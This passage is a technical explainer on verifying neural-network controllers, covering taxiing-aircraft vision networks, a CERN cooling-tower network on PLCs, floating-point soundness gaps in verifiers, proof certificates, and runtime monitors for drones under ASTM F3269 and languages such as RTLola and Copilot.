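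The model has three offset bands and three headings, so the network can give nine different reports. The algorithm starts from the states that violate a limit and works backwards, ruling out every report after which the system is no longer guaranteed to avoid a violation. The reports that remain form the assumption.

If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, it has to turn left immediately. The controller does so for three of the nine reports: "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". The first two are wrong but harmless. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing straight, any action except a right turn is safe, so six of the nine reports are acceptable.

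Nobody can define the images, but engineers can now derive from the controller and the aircraft which answers are acceptable for each true position, instead of guessing. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses these results to help write requirements for the network. The researchers consider it infeasible to prove that the network meets those requirements, so developers can only test it on labelled images.

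The assumption can also serve as a runtime monitor. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, but it can calculate where the aircraft must be from its starting position and the modelled effect of each command. If the aircraft starts in the centre and the controller turns it right, the next report must produce a left turn. Otherwise the monitor stops the aircraft. The monitor needs seven states for three offset bands and 301 for 101 bands, which took 82 seconds to compute.

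The monitor's guarantee still holds through a minute of glare because it doesn't require errors to be independent. However, it relies on the model of the aircraft's motion. If a gust or a slippery patch moves the aircraft into a different band than the model predicts, the monitor's calculated position is wrong from then on.

It would also stop the aircraft often. With the error rates in the published model, the chance of a stop by the second image is about 8 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that this chance approaches 100 percent as the journey gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate version of the network. The guarantee holds, but with the present TaxiNet the aircraft is unlikely to finish a long journey without being stopped.

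### Images from a generative model

Another option is to train a second network to draw the images, then verify the controller on every image that network can draw. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* with a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. One draws images, and the other tries to tell them from the training images.

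The generator takes four inputs: the aircraft's offset, its heading, and two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as which part of a painted dash is in view. Connecting the generator to the network that steers the aircraft gives a combined network with those four inputs. This is similar to how the imitation of the sensor's blur was connected to the wildfire detector.

The researchers divided the possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the range of steering commands over every image the generator could produce for that cell, and then which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with its heading within 10 degrees of the centreline reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing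 outwards, probably because they have too little room to turn.

At every step, this proof allows for the worst image the generator can produce, including the same misleading image each time, so it covers persistent errors, which the error-rate model does not. But it does not cover images the generator cannot produce. Sydney Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and they leave other weather and times of day to future work. They also found that the generator often produced flawed images when its two extra inputs were near their limits, so they narrowed the range of those inputs, which also narrowed the guarantee.

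The generator was tested by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce. For the training image with the largest distance, the nearest generated image showed the edge line at a slightly different angle. This is encouraging, but the test used the same images the generator was trained on.

The method also requires small networks. This study used a smaller controller than the full TaxiNet, one that read greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists this reduction among the simplifications that made the proof tractable. The error-rate method can use the full TaxiNet because it only needs the network's outputs.

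### Better stand-ins for the camera

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced the generator's arbitrary inputs with physical quantities such as lighting. A guarantee then covers a stated range of conditions instead of a range of inputs with no physical meaning. On the taxiing images, their model had a typical pixel error of 0.0320, compared with 0.0407 for the earlier generator, which was about the same size. They did not repeat the taxiing proof with the new model.

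One test of the verification method used automatic emergency braking, where a car has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. The task has 10,000 cells, each covering a small range of distances and speeds. A cell counts as unsafe if any starting distance and speed in it leads to a collision, which may include starts where even full braking could not prevent one.

| Camera images | Source of the images | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
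|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Earlier generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | New model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An earlier method had left 3,868 of the greyscale cells unresolved. Almost all the unresolved colour cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed, and they estimate that finishing the job would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. The images are still only 32 by 32 pixels and come from a driving simulator, and no proof connects them to a real camera.

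For the colour results, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the network that estimates the distance to the obstacle. The original uses attention, the main mechanism in transformers, which current verifiers handle poorly. In about ten GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with the replacement but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. However, the replacement's average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the attention network, so an engineer who chose the replacement because it is easier to verify would get more proofs about a car that judges distance less accurately.

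## A cooling-plant controller and the code that runs

The proofs about the wildfire detector and the taxiing controller treat a neural network as a mathematical function. The program that a machine runs computes this function only approximately, so a proof about the function may not hold for the program. Engineers at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, faced this problem when they tried to verify a small network meant for an industrial controller.

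The network is a research prototype that would run cooling towers for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest accelerator. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) analysed a preliminary version in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*. Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023) state in capital letters in their slides, *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*, that CERN had not deployed the network.

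### What the network would replace

Hot water enters the top of a cooling tower and falls through air that enters at the bottom. In ventilation mode a fan drives the air, in showering mode the fan is off, and in bypass mode the water skips the spray. The controller chooses the mode and fan speed, and must keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible. Cooling and air conditioning take about 12 percent of the LHC's electricity, according to Monteiro, Bunijevac and colleagues.

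Researchers had designed a predictive controller for this task. At every time step, it uses a model of the towers to find the cheapest series of actions that respects the limits, then carries out only the first action. This takes more memory and computation than is easily available on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that runs much industrial equipment. The network imitates the predictive controller's choices using a fraction of the memory and computation. It takes in three temperatures, has four hidden layers of eight neurons each, and outputs a mode and a fan speed.

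Even predictive control is still unusual at CERN. *Model Predictive Control for Industrial Control Systems at CERN* (Schofield, 2025) reports that classical methods dominate the laboratory's technical infrastructure.

In *A Deep Learning Approach to HVAC Control Systems*, Hovaldt Højrup (2026) trained several networks to imitate a predictive controller for air conditioning at another CERN facility. The best one cut computing time by a factor of about 460 and kept temperatures within bounds for a simulated week, but it would be difficult to verify because it was a transformer.

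### Six properties and one proof

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues checked six properties with three tools. PLCverif is CERN's tool for model checking PLC programs, Z3 is a general-purpose solver, and nnenum is a neural-network verifier. The table gives times in seconds. The first two rows each cover several queries, so their times are averages.

| Property | Result | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
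| The network can select each mode | Examples found | 4,932 | 454 | Under 1 |
| The fan speed can fall in each of four ranges | Examples found | 6,162 | 1,741 | Under 1 |
| In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60 to 100 percent | Counterexample | 2,469 | 1,049 | Not possible |
| If all temperatures rise in ventilation mode, the mode stays the same | Counterexample | 144 | 727 | Under 1 |
| The calculation of the mode scores never overflows | Proved | 11 | Not possible | Not possible |
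| A slight change in temperature does not change the mode | Counterexample | 3,517 | 2,820 | Not possible |

For the first two properties, the engineers asked the tools to prove that a mode or speed never occurs, so they wanted a counterexample. The last property has to fail somewhere, because any controller that uses more than one mode must switch at some temperature. Its counterexamples show where the controller switches. The failures on fan speed and rising temperatures are unexpected behaviour, and the engineers planned to look for a better network.

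All six are open-loop properties. None requires the water to stay within its temperature limits, which is the controller's purpose. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left closed-loop verification to future work.

### Model checking the controller's code

In each cycle, a PLC reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. PLCverif translates the program into a graph of its possible steps, simplifies the graph and passes it to a model checker. The model checker for the cooling towers was CBMC, which writes out each loop a fixed number of times and gives the result to a solver. No loop in the network's code runs more than eight times, so nine copies are enough to cover every run. Two copies of the whole PLC cycle allow a property to compare one cycle with the next.

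PLCverif was the slowest tool, but it could express all six properties and checked the program intended for the PLC. To use nnenum, the researchers had to copy the network's weights by hand into another format. They also had to remove the final step that turns scores into probabilities, and split the network in two because nnenum accepts only one output. After the split, nnenum could not check a rule involving both mode and fan speed. The researchers also tried α,β-CROWN, the verifier used for the wildfire detector, but could not use it because of compatibility and reproducibility problems.

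The researchers recommend using PLCverif for as many properties as possible and a network verifier for those that take too long. They also recommend replaying the network verifier's counterexamples in a PLC simulator, because the verifier uses different number types. When they did this for a violation of the fan-speed rule, the simulated PLC misbehaved in the same way.

Trying every combination of temperatures was easier in this case, because the engineers had limited each temperature to one decimal place within a range a few degrees wide. That left 273,921 combinations, and a Python program checked every property on all of them in 288 seconds. With two decimal places there would be 261 million combinations, and the same program would need about three days. PLCverif's single proof also covers only temperatures with one decimal place, so the PLC would have to round its sensor readings for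 the proof to apply.

The printed specifications also contain mistakes. The fan speed is a percentage in one assertion and a fraction in the next. Ventilation is mode 0 in the fan-speed rule and mode 2 in the rule about rising temperatures. The fan-speed rule also lacks a "NOT", so read literally it requires the fan to be outside its permitted range in every cycle. These may be misprints, since the simulator confirmed the fault, but a model checker would not flag them because each assertion is still a valid formula.

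PLCverif has a stronger record on conventional programs. CERN's engineers used it on the system that keeps people out of radiation areas at FAIR, an accelerator facility in Germany. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) reports that the work made the requirements less ambiguous and revealed discrepancies in the program, which the developers corrected.

This method is much harder to apply to neural networks. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) concludes that model checking does not suit deep networks or networks with many inputs, because the number of states is enormous and floating-point calculations take a lot of computation to analyse. It adds that IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, does not cover neural networks for safety systems, although newer standards such as ISO/IEC 24029 recommend formal methods.

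### A network in use without a proof

CERN uses a neural network to help align crystals in the LHC. Each crystal must be at a very precise angle to deflect stray particles into an absorber. As a crystal rotates, the network classifies readings from two radiation monitors, and human operators use its output to find the right position.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) examined whether plausible noise could change the network's output. A formal proof was difficult because, before the network receives a set of readings, a program subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Both quantities change with the noise, and most verifiers need special methods to handle the division and square root.

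The researchers therefore searched for counterexamples without trying to prove that none exist. They allowed noise of up to 12 percent of each signal's standard deviation, which they consider a conservative limit. For 79.4 percent of 296 test samples, the search found no noise that changed the network's answer. Retraining on the counterexamples raised this to 86.2 percent. These figures are upper limits on the network's robustness, because a better search might find more failures.

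When the researchers searched for counterexamples by changing the preprocessed numbers directly, the network appeared to withstand noise on only 9.5 percent of the samples. Most of the apparent counterexamples were inputs that the preprocessing could never produce. After the researchers ran these counterexamples through the real software, the figure rose to 76.7 percent.

### Why the order of a sum matters

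Even without preprocessing, a program can differ from the mathematical network because computers round numbers. Double precision, a standard 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Just above 10¹⁶, it can represent only even whole numbers. The number 10¹⁶ + 1 is halfway between two of them, and the usual rounding rule turns it into 10¹⁶. The order of operations therefore changes the result:

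(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

A neuron adds up many products, and the network's mathematical description does not specify the order of addition. A graphics processor splits the sum among many small processors and combines the partial sums. According to *TAO* (2025), the result can depend on how the software schedules this work and which operations it merges. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may also combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice.

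Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but raising x by 0.00000286 lowers the result to 0.93749994. This happens because 32-bit numbers are spaced more widely above 16 than below it, so the addition in the denominator rounds up and the denominator grows by 0.00000381, more than x did.

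### Theoretical and practical soundness

A carefully built verifier allows for rounding in its own calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that this is not enough and distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its limits always contain the exact output of the mathematical network, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could produce.

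A sum of four numbers shows the difference:

1 + 1 + 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶

Adding from left to right gives 2, and every step is exact. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic in this order gets a range containing only 2, which is correct for the mathematical sum. But if a deployed program starts with 10¹⁶, each 1 disappears when it is added, and the result is 0, which is outside the verifier's range. If the verifier also starts with 10¹⁶ and rounds its limits outwards, its range is 0 to 4, which contains both results.

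Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this problem, because it would still give 2. Szász and colleagues proved that whenever a program may add numbers in any order, there are inputs and an order of calculation for which interval arithmetic misses a possible output. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not reliably find the lowest possible result.

To test real verifiers, they built hidden switches out of sums like this one and put them into a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network classified 98.11 percent of the test images correctly under some conditions and only 0.11 percent under others. With one of the switches, accuracy changed between these two figures when the number of images processed together on a graphics processor went from one to ten.

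Szász and colleagues then gave the altered networks to eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, whose methods are now part of α,β-CROWN. All eight missed a switch that responded to a change in numerical precision and another that responded to a rare order of addition. All eight caught the easiest switch. Some also caught one of medium difficulty, which the researchers attribute to luck.

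These networks were sabotaged, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce weights of around 10¹⁶. Some evidence also suggests that the gap is usually small. Manino and colleagues translated networks from the yearly verification competition into C code and reran the known counterexamples. For 206 of the 208 violated properties, at least one counterexample still worked. This is weaker evidence about proofs, since a counterexample is a single input and a proof covers a whole range. For an honestly trained network, rounding probably matters most where a proof holds by a very small margin. An operator who gets a network from an untrusted supplier has more reason to worry.

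Szász and colleagues describe conditions under which a practically sound verifier could exist, though they do not offer one. If a program always adds numbers in a known order, bound propagation can use the same order, precision and rounding. A PLC is promising because the published code for the cooling towers adds the products one by one in a fixed loop. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit.

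### Verifying the floating-point program

The most direct response is to verify the program, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested whether existing software verifiers could do this. They wrote 912 small C programs, 450 that satisfy their specification and 462 that violate it. The programs range from a single mathematical function to networks with 170,000 parameters. They gave each of eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program.

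| What the program computes | Programs | Correct verdicts, average tool | Wrong verdicts, average tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of a network | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| An activation function, such as ReLU | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| A standard function, such as a logarithm | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| A network built for the benchmark | 380 | 6 to 10% | 0 to 4% |
| A network from the yearly competition | 331 | 0 to 3% | 0% |

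CBMC, the model checker used for the cooling towers, gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. All the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which supports CERN's practice of replaying counterexamples and is mildly reassuring about the one property that CBMC proved for the cooling towers. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. It also produced the most correct proofs, but for only 76 of the 450 correct programs.

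Many false alarms came from programs that call standard functions, such as the exponential, whose code the verifier does not have. When the researchers supplied that code, almost all of CBMC's wrong verdicts on these programs disappeared.

Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of ESBMC, wrong verdicts fell from ten to zero, but correct verdicts also fell, from 231 to 114. Verifiers for mathematical networks still perform far better.

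### Proof certificates

The verifier is another source of doubt, because it is a large program with faults of its own. Checking all of its code would be nearly infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). If the verifier issues a certificate for each proof, users have to trust only the small program that checks the certificates. A counterexample needs no certificate, because anyone can confirm it by running it through the network.

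The toy network from the opening section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) with x between 0 and 1, shows what a certificate contains. To prove that y never reaches 0.6, the verifier assumes y ≥ 0.6 and splits the problem at x = 0.5:

1. Below the split, y = x and x ≤ 0.5. Combining these with y ≥ 0.6 gives 0 ≥ 0.1, which is impossible.
2. Above the split, y = 0.5. Combining this with y ≥ 0.6 again gives 0 ≥ 0.1.

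The certificate records the split and, for each side, the number by which to multiply each constraint so that adding them up produces a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such numbers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Finding them may take hours, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. If a rounding error gives the verifier the wrong numbers, the sum will not produce a contradiction and the checker will reject the proof.

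Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce certificates of this kind. Its first checker was written in C++ with floating-point arithmetic, which raised the same doubts about rounding. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of its core method. In the reported tests, both checkers accepted all of Marabou's proofs, and the original took about 0.05 seconds per proof.

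Certificates are not yet a routine part of verification. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) notes that only some of the tool's features work when it records a proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that certificates can become exponentially large because each split adds to them. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a small checker for the CROWN family of verifiers, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The checker treats the outside verifier as untrusted and checks the limits it exports. Rebuilding all of α,β-CROWN inside Lean is still under way.

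A certificate about the mathematical network removes the need to trust the verifier, but it doesn't make the result practically sound. In the example with 10¹⁶, the deployed program could still output 0 even with a valid certificate that the sum is 2.

### An exact meaning for network files

To connect the two kinds of proof, engineers need an exact definition of what the program should compute. Developers often exchange networks as ONNX files, which list a network's operations and weights. Manino and colleagues point out that the format doesn't necessarily specify the order of arithmetic operations, so the same file can give different results on different machines.

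A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX), whose members include Airbus and Thales, is defining a stricter version of ONNX for safety-critical systems. *Dependable AI*, an announcement by member company Critical Software, describes two papers accepted for conferences in 2026. The first defines each operation both mathematically and as an implementation, proves that the implementation matches the mathematics, and extracts C code from the implementation. The second does similar work for the graph that connects the operations, and proves that the implementation always gives the same result for the same input.

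The group plans to use the verified code as a reference for testing faster implementations. A product that runs a faster version would therefore have been tested against the reference but not proved to match it. A manufacturer that could accept slower code might instead compile the reference version with a verified compiler such as CompCert and install that.

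## Runtime monitors on autonomous aircraft

Verifiers can rarely prove much about the program that runs a neural network once they account for rounding. Aircraft engineers can instead verify only the much smaller program that takes control away from it. The cruise-control monitor was one such program.

Engineers call the general arrangement the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write in *ASTM F3269* that Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998 and Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001. An unverified controller normally flies the aircraft, while a monitor predicts the effect of each command. In the version that *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes, the command goes through unchanged if the predicted next state is in a set of safe states. Otherwise, a switch replaces it with a command from a backup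 controller simple enough to verify.

The US Air Force already uses this arrangement on its F-16s, with the human pilot as the unverified controller. If an F-16 is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot is disoriented or incapacitated, an automatic system takes over. The backup is a fixed manoeuvre, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as a roll and a pull. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

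### The last moment to switch

Suppose a drone must stay above 30 metres. As in cruise control, the monitor has to leave enough height for the furthest the controller could make the drone descend before the next check, plus the height the drone would lose while the backup stops the descent.

Suppose the monitor checks once a second, the controller can change the descent speed by up to 2 m/s each second, and the backup can reduce it by 3 m/s each second. A drone descending at 10 m/s could fall 11 metres before the next check and reach 12 m/s. The backup would then need 12²/(2 × 3) = 24 metres to stop it. The controller can therefore keep control only if the drone is at least 11 + 24 = 35 metres above the limit.

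| Descent speed | Worst fall before the next check | Fall while the backup recovers | Lowest altitude for keeping the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 5 m | 6 m | 41 m |
| 7 m/s | 8 m | 13.5 m | 51.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 11 m | 24 m | 65 m |

The calculation uses a reachable set, which contains every state the drone could be in after a given time. If the drone is at 60 metres and descending at 10 m/s, a second later it will be between 49 and 51 metres, descending at 8 to 12 m/s. In the worst of these states, the backup would stop the drone only at 25 metres, which is too low. So the monitor has to switch to the backup now, while the backup can still stop the drone at about 43 metres.

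Real aircraft move in more complicated ways, so their reachable sets are harder to compute. Engineers can do the work in advance and store the safe set, or the aircraft's computer can predict the backup's path during flight and keep the latest path it found to be safe. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), finding reachable sets in flight takes a lot of computation, and the sets become too large. They become too large because the program encloses the reachable states in a simple shape, such as a box, that includes some states the aircraft can't reach, and this excess grows with every step. The result is still safe, but the monitor switches to the backup earlier than it needs to.

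### What the ASTM standard requires

ASTM International first issued a standard for this arrangement, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It applies mainly to unmanned aircraft with a function that was not developed to accepted aerospace practices, such as a machine-learning controller or off-the-shelf software.

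The designer has to surround the untrusted function with trusted components: an input manager that checks incoming data, a monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these components must meet the level of assurance that the function would otherwise have needed.

The designer must also set two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of safe behaviour, and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The inner limit triggers the recovery function, so the distance between the two must allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. In the example above, the outer limit is 30 metres, and the last column of the table gives the inner limit.

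The aircraft may operate only where at least one monitor and one recovery function are both known to work. For example, if a drone's parachute needs 40 metres to open and its monitor needs GPS, which is unreliable between tall buildings, the drone must stay above 40 metres and away from tall buildings.

ASTM recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and measures against frequent switching, but requires neither. The standard also does not require a mathematical proof, and a designer can use any acceptable engineering practice to show compliance. It appeals to manufacturers mainly because they should be able to update the untrusted function after certification without repeating most of the work.

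### From a sentence to a monitor

Consider the requirement "if altitude falls below 50 metres, a climb begins within 2 seconds". Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, expresses it as

always (altitude < 50 → within 2 seconds (climbing)).

A stream language expresses it as equations that the monitor updates with every reading. With one reading per second, two equations and an alarm condition are enough:

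- climbing = altitude > previous altitude
- count = previous count + 1 if altitude < 50 and the drone is not climbing, and 0 otherwise
- raise an alarm if count reaches 3

Three readings in a row span two seconds. The table applies the monitor to ten readings:

| Time (s) | Altitude (m) | Climbing | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | – | 0 | |
| 1 | 51 | No | 0 | |
| 2 | 49 | No | 1 | Waiting |
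| 3 | 48 | No | 2 | Waiting |
| 4 | 49 | Yes | 0 | Climb began in time |
| 5 | 51 | Yes | 0 | |
| 6 | 49 | No | 1 | Waiting |
| 7 | 47 | No | 2 | Waiting |
| 8 | 45 | No | 3 | Alarm |
| 9 | 46 | Yes | 0 | Climb began too late |

The monitor stores only the previous altitude and the count, however long the flight lasts. At 6 seconds the drone could still comply, so the alarm comes only at 8 seconds, when the drone has sunk to 45 metres. An engineer using this alarm to trigger a backup would have to allow for that delay.

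The requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because a drone that repeatedly sinks for two seconds and climbs for one satisfies it all the way to the ground. Even very short specifications can contain similar mistakes. An example in *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (2025) raises an alarm if two consecutive altitude readings differ by more than 10, which could mean a faulty sensor. It treats the altitude before the first reading as zero, so a first reading of 120 immediately triggers a false alarm.

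*From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Munoz and colleagues, 2020) describes NASA's Monitoring ICAROUS project, which lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English. One tool translates the requirements into temporal logic, so engineers don't have to write it by hand, and another turns the logic into monitors that run on an unmanned aircraft.

### RTLola on a research helicopter and a cargo drone

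RTLola is a stream language that can compute statistics over time, such as an average altitude over the last minute. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) used it to build monitors for superARTIS, a large unmanned research helicopter owned by the German Aerospace Center. They had scheduled a flight test, but their results come from replaying recordings of earlier flights and ground tests to the monitor in real time.

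The helicopter's monitors follow three specifications. The first raises an alarm if the helicopter crosses a geofence, a polygon that marks the permitted area. The second checks the GPS receiver by counting its updates and the satellites in range, and the third compares GPS readings with the accelerometer. Each specification runs as a circuit on a programmable chip, which is separate from the flight computer and cannot slow it down.

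Each of the three specifications needs less than 600 bytes of memory and at most 2.1 watts of power. But each uses between 46 and 71 percent of the chip's logic circuits, so all three would probably not fit on one chip.

In a replayed reconnaissance mission, the monitor detected all twelve crossings of the geofence. Another replay used data from an aircraft that someone had pushed around an enclosed yard by hand. Signals bouncing off the walls had caused errors of up to 1.5 m/s in the GPS speed, and the monitor raised 113 alarms about the GPS receiver and 36 about disagreements with the accelerometer. Many of these alarms had the same cause, so they don't represent 149 separate faults.

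Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, then spent three years using RTLola with Volocopter, a German company that designs electric air taxis. The test flights used its cargo drone, which can carry 200 kilograms. The monitors covered several properties:

- The drone is always in a recognisable phase of flight.
- If the remote-control computer loses its connection to the main controller, it switches to the secondary one within 200 milliseconds.
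- The drone stays inside the geofence, with an estimate of the time until it would leave.
- Position reports from other aircraft, which an attacker could fake, agree with a second sensor.

Only some of the monitors reached flight testing. The phase and geofence monitors ran in the ground station and informed the remote pilot, so they could not take control of the drone. Baumeister and colleagues give no memory or timing figures and no count of alarms. Their main finding is that the specifications stayed the same from log analysis to flight testing, while the connections to the drone's fast-changing hardware and software kept changing. They therefore put all data conversion in a separate layer, so that engineers could adapt it without changing a monitor they had already tested.

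### Copilot on NASA's drones

NASA's stream language, Copilot, generates monitors in C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

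Copilot rejects any specification that would need an unlimited history. A monitor that averages the last five readings stores five numbers and overwrites the oldest. For the Langley drones, the team also used randomised tests and measuring tools as evidence that the monitors used limited time and memory. Their account of the flights gives no figures for time use, memory use or the number of alarms.

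Another Copilot monitor checks whether two aircraft are "well clear" of each other. If s is the intruder's relative position and v its relative velocity, the aircraft will be closest after

t = −(s·v)/(v·v).

An intruder 3,000 metres ahead and 400 metres to the side, closing at 100 m/s, will pass 400 metres away in 30 seconds. The horizontal check fails if the aircraft are already too close, or if the passing distance and the time until the pass are both below their thresholds. The monitor raises an alarm if both this check and a similar vertical check fail.

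### What a verified monitor is

If the aircraft's safety depends on the monitor, a bug in the monitor is as dangerous as one in the controller. Scott and colleagues built a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the generated C program agrees with its specification. The proof has two parts:

1. At the start, the program's memory matches the specification's starting values.
2. If the two match before a step and receive the same readings, they raise the same alarms during the step and still match afterwards.

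Together these two parts cover a flight of any length, just as the loop invariant did for a car journey. A solver checks both automatically. For the well-clear monitor, the one difficult query took less than a second.

While developing the tool, the team found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe uses of memory. In one case, a function that should return 0 when its input is 0 returned 1 in the generated code. The Copilot developers have fixed all of these bugs.

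The proof treats operations such as addition and square root as black boxes and shows that the program applies the same ones in the same order as the specification. This avoids the problem of sums that change with the order of addition, as long as the compiler preserves that order. But the tool checks the program with compiler optimisations turned off, so users who turn them on for the aircraft have to trust the compiler. Users also have to make sure that their own alarm-handling code doesn't overwrite the monitor's memory.

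A verified monitor can still have the wrong specification. The geofence specification printed in the superARTIS study appears to miss crossings when the helicopter flies exactly east or west. It draws a line between the helicopter's last two positions, finds where this line meets the fence, and raises an alarm only if the latitude of that point is strictly between the latitudes of the two positions. When the helicopter flies exactly east or west, the two latitudes are equal, so no point can be strictly between them. The twelve crossings in the replayed mission did not reveal this problem. A proof that the circuit matches the specification wouldn't reveal it either, because the circuit would miss the same crossings.

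### Certificates that a network has learned

A Simplex monitor needs a set of safe states, which can be hard to work out by hand. One alternative is to train a second neural network to describe it. This network computes a number B for each state and is called a neural certificate. It guarantees safety if it meets three conditions:

1. B is at least 0 in every starting state.
2. B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
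3. Wherever B is at least 0, it falls no faster than α(B), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition lets B fall quickly while it is large but stops it from falling once it reaches 0. B starts at 0 or above, so it never becomes negative and the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the water tank in the opening section, B could be 1 − x, where x is the water level. The third condition then requires the level to stop rising by the time the tank is full.

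Training does not guarantee that the network meets these conditions, and checking them in every state can take too long. In July 2025, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, proposed checking them during operation, and only in the states that the system could soon reach:

1. Compute every state the system could reach within a short time (the horizon), given the limits on the controller's commands. The controller itself can be a black box.
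2. If none of these states is unsafe, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a point between the current state and an unsafe one where B = 0, and check the conditions around it. If B is a ReLU network, it is linear in any region where no ReLU switches on or off, so a check within one region is fast.
4. Continue with the neighbouring regions until the check has covered every reachable part of the boundary B = 0. If a condition fails anywhere, raise an alarm.

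The system keeps moving while the monitor runs its check. If the monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds, each check has to finish within 0.1 seconds, and its result must remain valid for another 0.1 seconds until the next one is ready. The horizon therefore has to be at least 0.2 seconds longer than the time the backup needs.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of one satellite approaching another. They ran 323 approaches from random starting points with each of four certificates:

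| Certificate network | Full check in advance | Alarms, 4-second horizon | Alarms, 20-second horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Counterexample in 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The method found that the eight-layer certificate was faulty, a question the full check had failed to settle. The exact counts are less certain, because the eight-layer network's approaches with and without alarms total only 306 at the 20-second horizon.

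The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well within the 100-millisecond limit. However, the guarantee holds only if every check finishes in time, and the average does not rule out an occasional slow one. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks could take longer near the boundary of the certified region, where a late result would be most dangerous.

### Sensors, false alarms and fallbacks

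A geofence monitor can give the wrong result if the GPS position is wrong, just as the monitor on the water tank could if its flow meter were stuck. The input manager in ASTM's standard is meant to catch bad data, for instance by rejecting compass readings outside 0 to 360 degrees, but a compass stuck at 90 degrees would pass that test. Comparing two different sensors is more effective, and the superARTIS monitor found disagreements between the GPS and the accelerometer this way.

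Such comparisons can also cause false alarms. A simplified version of the superARTIS check calculates the aircraft's position from the accelerometer and raises an alarm if the result differs from the GPS position by more than 0.5 metres. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² would push the difference past this limit after ten seconds. The full specification avoids the problem by comparing changes in speed instead.

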